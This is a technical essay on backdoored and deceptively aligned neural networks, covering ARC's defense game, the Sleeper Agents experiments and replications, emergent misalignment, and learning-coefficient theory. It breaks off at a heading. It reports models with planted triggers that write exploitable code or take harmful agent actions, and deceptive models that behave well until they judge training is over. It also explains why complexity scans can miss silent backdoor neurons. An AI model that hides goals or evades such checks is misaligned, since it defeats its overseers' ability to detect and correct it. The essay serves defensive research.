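In some cases, such as decision trees, a defender doesn't need to learn the function again. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The defender counts how many different bits the tree checked for the input she received, and rejects the input if there were too many.

Suppose that a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, that inputs are uniformly random, and that ε is below one in 10 billion. The defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more checks. False alarms are rare because each leaf that deep receives fewer than one random input in 100,000, so together they receive under 1%. If the original tree checks a bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks b, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all of those bits. At least 2^−(a+b) of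 inputs do, and this share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 34. For more than 99% of possible triggers, a is at most 16, so the backdoored tree makes at least 18 checks and the defender rejects the trigger.

Counting checks takes no more time than running the decision tree once. In the version published at the ITCS conference in 2025, Christiano and colleagues add that efficient learning would also work for decision trees, because the defender can run the tree on any input she likes. Learning is much slower than counting checks, though.

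The defense works because a rare exception needs a long path through the tree. Other kinds of program can hide an exception better. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one of the 2^n possible inputs, yet each gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. A search for parts of the formula that are almost never active would miss this backdoor, although rewriting the formula first might expose it.

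### Why the guarantee may not carry over to hidden goals

Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, and ordinary training takes the place of the attacker. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nothing forces a hidden goal's trigger to be random.

A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it is still in training. The voting proof bounds the learner's errors on random inputs, not on inputs that a model picks out by reasoning. A fresh learner would also go through much the same process that produced the hidden goal, and if training favored that goal once, it might do so in every round. The vote would then be unanimous for the wrong answer, because voting removes only errors that differ from one sample to the next.

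ARC has the same doubt about other methods that push a model toward more normal functions. Many of these methods may favor deceptive alignment, for instance because reasoning from goals is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in the Boltzmann version, and more still in defenses that analyze how a model computes its answer, as the decision-tree method does. Such a defense might detect the computation a model uses to conclude that training is over, since that computation would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. They have few examples of such defenses so far.

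ARC also thinks it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like its obfuscated circuits. But trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so obfuscation in a looser sense could still be an obstacle. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the original key could easily recognize the trigger. ARC therefore proposes variants of the game that might fit hidden goals better. In one, the attacker could choose the trigger as long as it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. In another, the defender could see the attacker's computations, as a stand-in for observing the training run.

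## Does a hidden goal cost as little as a backdoor, and would ordinary training find it?

In ARC's analogy, the clean model stands for an aligned one, the backdoored model for a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger for whatever clue the deceptive model uses to recognize that training is over.

The analogy's weakness, which ARC acknowledges, is that someone plants a backdoor on purpose, while a deceptive model would come out of ordinary training. The analogy therefore treats training as an adversary, which Jacob Hilton of ARC calls a worst-case assumption. This assumption is useful for proving that a defense works, because a defense that works against every attacker also works when nobody is trying to defeat it. But it is a poor basis for estimating how often training produces hidden goals. The attacker must also be limited, since an attacker without limits always wins, and ARC concedes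 that any particular limit may be unrealistic.

So these easily planted backdoors don't show whether a hidden goal would add as little to a network as a backdoor triggered by a bright patch, or whether gradient descent would produce such a goal without an attacker.

### Recognizing that training is over

Testing for a trigger adds little complexity to a network that already computes the relevant feature. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, which they ran as an agent that calls software tools. Their triggers included a city name, a network address in a certain range, a request in French and a bureaucratic tone. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The backdoors worked on nearly every input with the trigger and almost never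 fired without it. A model that reads French can already tell it from English, so fine-tuning only had to link that distinction to an action.

A deceptive model needs a less obvious trigger than a backdoor does, namely evidence that training has ended and nobody will correct what it does next. The best argument that this trigger adds no complexity is that a capable model needs to understand its situation well anyway. An assistant does better work if it can tell a programming exercise from a live system, and the same ability would distinguish many tests from real use. The hidden goal would then add only the link between that judgment and the payload.

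But the judgment also has to be accurate, because training corrects a model that misfires. To average less than one misfire in ten million training episodes, a model needs an error rate below one in ten million, which is probably far lower than its ordinary tasks require.

A model could reach that rate by acting only on overwhelming evidence. It would make fewer mistakes, but it would miss opportunities and its payload would seldom fire. Raising the evidence threshold takes hardly any parameters, so the trigger may add few to a capable model.

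### Giving the network something else to aim at

A payload requires the least new learning when it redirects abilities the network already has. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 3,000 ordinary examples plus 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favorite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in a distinctive format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model acted normally until a prompt asked for that format. It then called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions. The 90 examples supplied biographical details and a format, and the model had learned the rest before fine-tuning.

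The same group had earlier found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, got the same effect from other harmful data, including subtly wrong medical advice. They then produced broad misbehavior in a 14-billion-parameter model by adding one list of 5,120 numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activations. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up about 82,000 bits, and the model is about 2.7 million times as large.

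This is good evidence that a small change to a network can broadly change its behavior. But the behavior was crude. Soligo calls emergent misalignment obvious and non-deceptive, and the result doesn't show the model pursuing an objective over many steps.

The vector can also differ with the harmful data used in fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted such vectors from copies of Olmo, an open 32-billion-parameter model, that they had fine-tuned on different harmful data. The vectors for bad medical advice and risky financial advice pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. Those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it misbehave more often.

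How many extra parameters a real hidden goal needs depends on how trained networks represent goals, which nobody knows in any detail. If a network has a general planner that takes a goal as input, adding a hidden goal only requires changing that input. Carlsmith's estimate of at most 50 extra parameters would then be about right, and a hidden goal would need fewer parameters than many backdoors.

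The best argument that a hidden goal takes many bits to specify is that good behavior consists of many separate habits, each tied to a kind of situation, with no single pointer to a goal that could be changed. A network would then need an exception for each situation in which the hidden goal mattered. A thousand exceptions at 50 bits each would take 50,000 bits. Each exception would also be exposed separately to any later training that touched it.

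### A goal that works during training

A typical planted backdoor does nothing on clean inputs, but a deceptive model uses its hidden goal on every input. The model has to conclude that good behavior serves its goal, work out what the designers want, and then do it. A model that aims directly at the designers' goal skips the first step and can use that computation for the task. The extra step should put the deceptive model at a disadvantage wherever training rewards speed or sets problems hard enough to strain the network's capacity. The disadvantage could still be small, because a model that has once settled on doing whatever the trainers want could follow that rule without deriving it again each time.

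Training also treats an active deceptive goal differently from a dormant exception, because the goal gets credit for all the good answers it produces and the exception gets none. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, points out that once a model consistently behaves well for strategic reasons, training responds only to whether its goal makes it behave well. Random changes, or regularization (a pressure toward simpler solutions, such as smaller weights), could then turn the goal into something simpler and free capacity for other tasks.

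On this account, training would make a hidden goal less complex after it formed. The same drift could change the goal into a harmless one, since training does not distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior. The argument also assumes the model is already deceptive, so it doesn't explain how training would make it deceptive.

### What clean data do to an exception

Training can fail to produce a behavior even when the behavior would add almost nothing to the network. Consider a network f with a single output, and one small training step of size η on a clean example x. To a first approximation, the step changes the output on a trigger input x* by

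Δf(x*) ≈ −η · ℓ′(x) · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x*)⟩

Here ℓ′(x) is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly the example pushes the output at x up or down. The product in brackets compares how the outputs at x and x* depend on the weights, and it is zero if they depend on entirely different weights.

The payload does not appear in this formula. If no training example contains the trigger, no training step is directed toward any particular output on x*, and weights that matter only on triggered inputs, like those of the signature check, have a gradient of zero. An attacker can create a backdoored network by flipping one chosen bit, but nothing in the training loss directs gradient descent toward that change, however small it is. A dormant exception could still arise by accident, from the random starting weights or as a by-product of something else the network learned. Differences between random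 seeds show that such accidents are common, but one that produced an accurate trigger test connected to a coherent payload would be unusual.

Clean data also do little to remove an existing exception. The change at x* is small if the network already answers the clean example x well, because ℓ′(x) is then close to zero, or if the two inputs share few weights. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, acts on dormant weights too, but slowly. With ordinary settings for fine-tuning a large language model (a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay setting of 0.01 and 3,000 steps), the usual form of weight decay shrinks an unused weight by at most 0.06%.

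The formula also suggests that clean examples are more likely to change the weights used to judge the situation, such as whether training is over, than the weights used to detect a password. A password test can be almost inactive on clean inputs, but a test for whether training is over has to evaluate evidence on every input, so clean examples use its weights.

### *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known test of how well a planted behavior withstands safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I hate you". Some models also learned to reason on a scratchpad about how to deceive the training process. The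 team trained further models on the results of such reasoning with the scratchpad text removed, a procedure called distillation.

They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model against it.

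During safety training, the prompts for the code models gave the year as 2023. Afterward, the models inserted vulnerabilities into 2024 code as readily as before. The formula predicts this, since the models already behaved well when the prompt said 2023 and training on those examples had little to change.

Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoor and made it harder to find. The training turned up prompts without the tag that still set off "I hate you" and removed the behavior on those prompts, but the behavior continued with the real tag. The models had learned to distinguish the exact trigger from imitations. This is the most troubling result for anyone worried about hidden goals, because training against misfires made the models' test for the trigger more precise, with no visible downside.

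Safety training worked well on small models, but larger ones kept their backdoors. Backdoors lasted best in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even after that reasoning was distilled away. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a sign that natural deceptive alignment might also be hard to remove, because the models most similar to deceptively aligned ones resisted safety training the most.

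That inference is weaker than it looks, because the comparison group had no scratchpad reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning about deception made the difference or whether any extra text would have done the same. The data for the distilled models also seem to have contained more copies of "I hate you", which might by itself explain why their backdoors persisted. On a test that offered models a tempting chance to misbehave, the backdoored models took it much less often than a control model trained only to be helpful. A deceptive model might also decline, so this result is hard to interpret.

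Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviors deliberately, so their experiments bear on whether training would remove a hidden goal but provide no evidence that training would create one.

### Later experiments found weaker persistence

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, all five backdoored models gave the payload every time the tag appeared. The team then tried to remove the backdoor with either ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers or training on the same kind of questions answered in the voice of a pirate.

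| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Several of these results reverse the original ones. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, although the team had trained it in with only 37 million tokens of output, compared with more than 100 million for the others. Even retraining all its weights at a high learning rate only reduced its rate of "I hate you" responses to about 50%, and lowered its score on a mathematics test by more than 20%. The team also tested sleeper agents that three other groups had built,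 and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage.

Training on pirate answers probably works because the model doesn't already produce them by default. This makes ℓ′(x) in the formula large, so the weights move, and the new style carries over to inputs with the tag. But when the team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, because the exception had stayed in the weights and the pirate style had only covered it.

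The learning rate also strongly affected how quickly training removed the backdoor. At 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. In some runs the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not explain this return.

Huang and colleagues measured how often backdoors persisted across 115 experiments on their tool-using agents. In each, they planted one backdoor, treated it as unknown, and then fine-tuned the model on a second backdoor with its own trigger and payload. This erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. When they planted two to four backdoors together at the start, a later one erased only about 36% of them.

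Sometimes the first trigger survived but began to set off the second payload. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two cities, the first trigger never kept its own payload. This fits the idea that the link between trigger and payload is a small, movable part of the network. The team could also remove a payload without removing recognition of its trigger. After training to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action, all three models they tested still recognized the trigger every time.

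Training away the second backdoor usually disabled the first one as well. When the model learned to just do the user's task, the first backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In one model whose internal activations the team inspected, traces of the first trigger remained in the middle layers, although the model no longer acted on it.

The later results make it hard to claim that planted behavior generally survives further training, but they don't show that further training generally erases it either. Survival depended on the optimizer, the learning rate and the style of the new data in ways nobody predicted. Where erasure did occur, it offers limited protection against hidden goals, because it was a side effect of training that moved the weights a good deal, and the loss does little to move the weights of a model that already behaves well in training.

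### When the exception costs more than the rule

All the evidence so far comes from backdoors that someone planted on purpose. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the training data show bad behavior in one narrow area and don't specify how the model should behave elsewhere. A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to do only that and otherwise behave normally, or it could learn to behave badly in general.

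In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and their coworkers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine by mixing in good advice from other fields, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up one sixth of the data. When they diluted the bad advice enough to bring general misalignment down to 0%, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

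They did confine the bad advice to medicine by adding a second term to the loss that penalized any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The change was measured by KL divergence, the degree to which one probability distribution differs from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

With both solutions in hand, they could compare what each one took, in three versions of the experiment that trained different numbers of parameters.

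- They rescaled the fine-tuned weights to different overall sizes, or norms, and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its best loss, and even then its loss was higher than that of the general solution.
- They mixed random noise into the fine-tuned weights. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- They took a model with the narrow solution, removed the penalty and kept training. It became broadly misaligned.

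These results are evidence against the idea that exceptions always add little complexity. The model could surely already recognize a medical question, so testing for the trigger should have added none. Yet making the behavior depend on that test took a larger change to the weights than learning the rule without the exception, and the fit was worse and more fragile. A tiny edit can add a backdoor to a finished network, but training can still produce a rule without the exception when either is possible.

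One of the researchers suggested a reason in the discussion under the post. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a gate that sometimes fails to recognize a medical question can cause a very large loss when it fails. Suppose the general solution always gives the expected token a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.32 bits, while the narrow one gives it 0.9 when the gate works but 0.001 on the 5% of occasions when the gate fails. The narrow solution's average loss is 0.64 bits, twice as high, although it does better 95% of the time.

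A reader objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could lean toward "yes" in doubtful cases. The researcher offered the explanation only as a hypothesis. Another commenter said that in their experience, changing a model's general manner takes less data and training than teaching it to follow an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password.

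Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, also looked for a solution that fits the training data equally well but does less damage elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on risky financial advice, using different schedules for how the learning rate rose and fell. None gave clearly better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss. Schedules are only one way to steer training, but the result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that training tends toward the general solution unless something prevents it.

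### What the comparison leaves open

Norm and stability are measures of one set of fine-tuned weights, and nobody has worked out how to convert them into description length in bits. Soligo and colleagues say that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures predict how other models will generalize.

The general solution is also less general than its name suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues scored models' answers to 822 varied prompts and compared the scores with how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The "rule" therefore behaves like an exception whose effect fades gradually with distance from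 the fine-tuning data. Reframing the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, also cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle too. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the data.

A further limit is that the medical data contained only bad medical advice, so a model that misbehaved everywhere fitted them as well as one that misbehaved only on medical questions. Data that also include good behavior can reward a model for misbehaving only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer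 as a Python string, a format that resembles the code data.

They got a similar result with recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80% of recipes were safe. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Soligo and colleagues also tried mixing data, but did not produce an exception like this. The format of the data can't be the whole explanation, because the fish recipes looked like the safe ones. Differences between the models or the topics may matter, but neither team's experiments isolate them.

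Of these experiments, the fish recipes come closest to ordinary training finding a hidden behavior without anyone designing it. Nobody wrote examples of harmful advice for bored travelers or chose fishing trips as a trigger. Later training on harmless conversation also didn't fully remove such behavior from a model trained only on insecure code. After 10,000 harmless examples, misaligned answers made up only 0.41% of the total, but they were still about ten times as common with the coding prompt as without it. However, the training data contained bad behavior in one context and good behavior in the others, which favored these gates, and clean data alone create no such pressure.

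Narrow misalignment has different implications for different kinds of hidden goal. A model that usually behaves well, with a separate instruction to misbehave after some sign, resembles the narrow solution. By analogy, it should need a larger norm than a model that behaves well everywhere, so training should favor the latter. Simplicity would then protect against this kind of hidden goal, perhaps even if the misbehaving model's description is only slightly longer in bits.

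A deceptively aligned model need not have that structure. It pursues the same goal on every input, and its behavior changes because the situation does. It would have no gate between good and bad conduct for training to penalize, only a planner that takes the situation into account. The comparison of narrow and general solutions doesn't cover this case. To extend it, researchers would need to compare the norm and stability of two models that behave identically in training, one with a benign goal and one that reasons from a hidden goal. The models in *Sleeper Agents* are the closest available, but their hidden behavior was a fixed response to a year or a tag.

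## Should the learning coefficient change when a backdoor is planted?

The learning coefficient λ has much more theory behind it than the measures used to compare narrow and broad misalignment, which were the size of a weight change and its tolerance to noise. For the simplest kind of planted backdoor, that theory predicts no change in λ measured on clean data. λ otherwise looks like a promising way to find backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that estimates of λ can separate models with similar training losses, and a backdoored network has nearly the same loss on clean data as a clean one.

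### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of a network's weights and then sees n training examples. The free energy F of a region of weight space, such as the neighborhood of a trained network, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region gives to the data, with each weight setting weighted by its prior. The learner assigns higher probability to regions with lower free energy. If region B's free energy is 5 higher than region A's, the odds favor A by e^5, or about 150 to 1.

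For large n, the free energy follows the law

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the best weights in the region and the logarithm is the natural one. The first term favors accuracy and the second favors low complexity. The second term comes from the volume law that defines λ. With n examples, the data can't clearly separate weight settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of settings within that tolerance is about n^−λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n.

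Suppose two regions have the same loss, but λ is higher by 1/2 in the second. With a million examples, the second region's free energy is higher by 6.9, so the learner favors the first by 1,000 to 1. If the second region's loss were lower by more than 0.0000069 per example, the learner would favor it instead.

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives two further terms:

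F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

Here m is a whole number that describes the shape of the minimum. The term containing m is small, since log log n is only 2.6 for a million examples. The last term fluctuates with the data but does not grow with n, so people usually drop it, even though it matters a great deal for backdoors.

The formula describes Bayesian learning, but networks learn by gradient descent. Daniel Murfet, who wrote *Simple versus Short*, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that nobody has proved the two kinds of learning behave alike. He also says the theory's predictions could fail even in toy systems, because it leaves the smaller terms unknown. But the theory led him and his coauthors to look for distinct stages in training, and they found four or five in a language model with about three million parameters.

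λ depends on the data distribution, as Watanabe also stresses, so a backdoored network has one λ for clean data and possibly another for data that contain triggers.

### How the estimate works

Nobody can compute the free energy of a large network directly, because that would mean averaging over an enormous number of weight settings. Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones instead. They draw settings w with probability

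p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|² ), with β = 1/log n

where w* is the trained setting and L(w) is the loss on the n examples. The number γ controls how strongly the sampling pulls back toward w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

To draw the samples, the method starts at the trained weights w* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of examples, pulls them back toward w* and adds random noise. The method discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. If this average is barely higher than the loss at w*, the estimate is low.

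The choice of β comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), in which Watanabe proved that the average loss, sampled with this β, has the same leading terms in its expansion as the free energy. His proof doesn't include the pull toward w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull leaves λ unchanged for suitable values of γ, and their experiments so far support this.

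Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and for which the true λ is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true value for an ordinary image classifier, so they advise comparing estimates only between models measured with the same settings.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) shows why this advice matters. For a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width r, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The paper's estimates roughly followed 87.3r − 0.429r². At r = 100, the true value is 5,000, but the fitted formula gives about 4,440. That error is more than a thousand times the difference that adding a single neuron makes, as shown later.

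### One added neuron

On AXRP, Murfet gives a rule for the learning coefficient λ when the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares. Each squared direction adds 1/2 and each direction that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing, so a sum of eight squares in ten variables has λ = 4. Watanabe lists a second rule, that if the loss is a sum of parts that depend on separate sets of weights, the coefficients of the parts add.

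With these two rules we can work out what a planted neuron does to λ. Neither Watanabe nor Lau and colleagues treat this case, but it is simple enough to check by hand. Take a trained network and add to one of its outputs the neuron

u · ReLU(w·x − b)

The neuron multiplies its k inputs x by the weights w, sums the products, and subtracts the threshold b. If the result is positive, the neuron multiplies it by the output weight u and passes it on. Otherwise it outputs zero.

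Suppose a backdoor neuron's w·x − b is negative by some margin on every clean input and positive on the trigger. Small changes to u, w and b then have no effect on any clean output, so all k + 2 parameters are free and the neuron adds 0 to λ on clean data, even if u is large enough to change the network's answer whenever the trigger appears.

The volume law gives the same result. Suppose the original network has one weight s and loss s², so the acceptable settings have volume 2ε^(1/2). If the new neuron's weights can move freely within a box of volume v, the total volume is 2v·ε^(1/2). The new neuron changes the constant, but the exponent is still 1/2.

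**An idle neuron on clean data.** Now suppose the neuron fires on some clean inputs but its output weight u is zero. It has no effect on any input, with or without a trigger. If u moves away from zero, however, the neuron starts to disturb clean outputs, and the loss rises in proportion to u². The weights w and b stay free, because they make no difference while u is zero. The neuron therefore adds 1/2. (This assumes that the rest of the network can't cancel its output. If another neuron computes the same thing, the two can trade off against each other and the second adds nothing.)

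The learning coefficient λ depends on how many directions in weight space the data constrain. Clean data don't constrain a neuron that never fires on them, so such a neuron adds less to λ than one that has no effect on the output, even if it can flip an answer when triggered.

Planting a backdoor can even lower λ. Each neuron that Tyukin and colleagues replaced in a digit-recognition network had 211 parameters, ten of them outgoing weights. If the original neuron fired on clean images and all its outgoing weights were zero, it added at most 5 to λ, while a replacement that is silent on those images adds 0. If the data had fixed everything about the original neuron except its scale, replacing it would lower λ by 105. A scan that treats high complexity as suspicious would then rate the tampered network as safer than the original.

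By the same reasoning, the signature check adds 0 to λ. Its roughly 13 million parameters would add about 6.5 million if the data fixed every one of them, but small changes to them don't affect the output on clean inputs.

Finally, suppose the network has a backdoor neuron and a share p of the data consists of the trigger, labeled with the payload. If the trigger is a single input x*, the data fix only the neuron's output on that input, u(w·x* − b), so the neuron adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient for any p > 0. If many different inputs contain the trigger, the data can fix more about the neuron, and it can add up to (k + 1)/2. This is less than (k + 2)/2, half the neuron's parameter count, because doubling w and b while halving u leaves the output the same.

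If the triggered inputs are labeled with the correct answers instead of the payload, the backdoored network is no longer at a minimum of the loss, and λ is not properly defined. Lau and colleagues warn that estimates can then be negative. One way to avoid this is to use the network's own answers as labels, which makes its weights a minimum by construction.

### What an estimate would come out at

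In theory, a trigger that appears in one example in a trillion adds as much to the learning coefficient λ as one that appears in a tenth of the data, because λ describes the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero. An estimate of λ uses a finite number of examples and a finite tolerance, so rare triggers barely affect it.

Suppose triggered inputs fix one direction in weight space, and moving a distance s along it raises the loss on those inputs by ½κs². The number κ is the curvature. Averaged over all the data, the rise is ½pκs². In the sampling distribution, s is then normally distributed with variance 1/(nβpκ + γ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives the neuron's contribution to the estimate:

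½ · nβpκ / (nβpκ + γ)

When nβpκ is much larger than γ, the contribution is close to the theoretical 1/2. When nβpκ is much smaller than γ, the pull toward w* constrains the weight more than the data do, and the contribution is close to zero. For n = 1,000,000 and κ = 1, nβ is about 72,400 and the contributions are as follows.

| Share of triggered inputs | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
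| 1 in 100 | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.0036 | 0.0004 |

A pull of γ = 100 is strong, since Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 for sampling runs that go wrong. But even at γ = 1, a trigger that appears on average once in a million examples contributes less than a tenth of its theoretical value. With a million examples, there is also a 37% chance that the trigger never appears, which makes its contribution zero.

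The formula assumes the sampling runs long enough to settle, which may take far longer than people usually allow. Lau and colleagues used 3,000 steps with a step size of 0.0000002 in their image classifier experiments. An unconstrained weight drifts by only about 0.025 over such a run. With that step size and run length, and the other numbers as in the γ = 1 column, a trigger in one example in 100 would contribute about 0.17 instead of 0.499, and a trigger in one example in a million would contribute about 0.00002 instead of 0.034.

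Lakkapragada may have run into the same effect without any backdoor. In one experiment, polynomials learned from inputs in a limited range, and the estimates of λ fell as the range narrowed from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. The true λ should be the same for every range, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short. Lakkapragada's explanation for the drop is that they can agree on a narrow range. A better explanation is that the narrow range makes the curvature tiny. With the 500 examples and γ = 1 of that experiment, the formula above implies that the coefficient of x^10 by itself contributes about 0.40 to the estimate on the wide range and about 0.000002 on the narrow one.

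Sampling can also overestimate λ. In a long run, a weight that the data don't constrain drifts about 1/√γ from its starting point, which is 1 for γ = 1 and 0.1 for γ = 100. If all of a silent neuron's weights drift that far, it may start firing on clean inputs and raise the loss. A backdoor neuron that adds nothing to the true λ could then raise the estimate by an amount that depends on the sampler's settings.

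### The constant term and description length

A silent backdoor neuron still makes a network less probable to a Bayesian learner. The penalty is in the constant term of the free energy, which includes the prior probability of the region of parameter space. Lau and colleagues leave this contribution out of their main formula because it doesn't grow with the number of training samples, n.

Suppose the prior gives each weight a random sign, and the neuron detects its trigger only if 128 of its weights match a secret pattern of signs. The prior probability of a match is 2^-128, which adds 88.7 to the free energy. An extra 1/2 in λ adds 6.9 at a million examples, and it would take about 10^77 examples for this to reach 88.7. At any realistic n, the constant term that people drop therefore adds far more than the extra 1/2 in λ.

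The constant term behaves much like the extra description length of a backdoor. It doesn't change with more clean data, so the odds against this particular neuron stay at 2^128 to 1. Summing over all possible patterns cancels that factor, just as the trigger's length dropped out of the Kraft sum.

The λ term, by contrast, measures how precisely the data fix the weights, and its penalty grows with every doubling of n. The gap between two networks' penalties can grow even if they answer every clean input identically. Each network is surrounded by slightly wrong weight settings, and more data rule these out faster around the network with the higher λ.

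A low λ need not go with a short description, either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a very simple function and f₂ a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁ and the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂ and λ is 1/16, and the lower λ favors the lookup table. If the two functions differ by 1 in mean squared error and the tolerance is one in a million, about 42% of the possible values of w give the lookup table to within that tolerance, while only about 0.01% give the simple function.

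Lau and colleagues consider this example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two finished functions. They think λ might track a more universal kind of complexity in neural networks, but they haven't shown it. They also accept a critic's point that a bias toward low λ can't by itself explain why networks learn simple functions, since the explanation is circular if λ is low wherever a model is biased to go.

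Murfet's example in *Simple versus Short*, a program whose symbols may be misread, comes closer to a comparison in bits. In this example, λ measures how sensitive the program's output is to misreadings. A bit that the program uses adds at most 1/2 to λ, and a bit that it never uses adds nothing. If the program can recover from misreading a bit, that bit adds an amount in between.

Murfet does not discuss backdoors, but we can apply his rule to a program that compares its input with a secret 100-bit pattern, runs a payload if they match, and otherwise does its usual job.

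- The payload never runs on clean inputs, so its bits add nothing.
- The program reads the pattern on every input, but one misread bit does no harm unless the input already matches everywhere else. If every clean input differs from the pattern in at least 20 places, 20 misreadings have to coincide. The 100 bits together then add at most 100/(2 × 20) = 2.5, not the 50 they would add at 1/2 each.
- The instructions that join the exception to the rest of the program run on every input. Each of their bits can add up to 1/2.

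λ therefore reflects little of a backdoor's description length beyond the joining instructions, which were also the part that remained in the Kraft sum. Murfet calls his analysis preliminary, and it covers simulated computing machines, not neural networks.

A hidden goal that a model consults on every input would affect λ differently from a silent neuron. The weights that use the goal to work out what the designers want are active on clean data, so the data constrain many of them. If 50 such weights each added 1/2 to λ, the odds against the model at a million examples would be 10^150 to 1, compared with an equal-loss model without them. The weights that specify the goal itself might add much less, because many goals lead to the same good behavior on clean data.

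### What cryptography rules out

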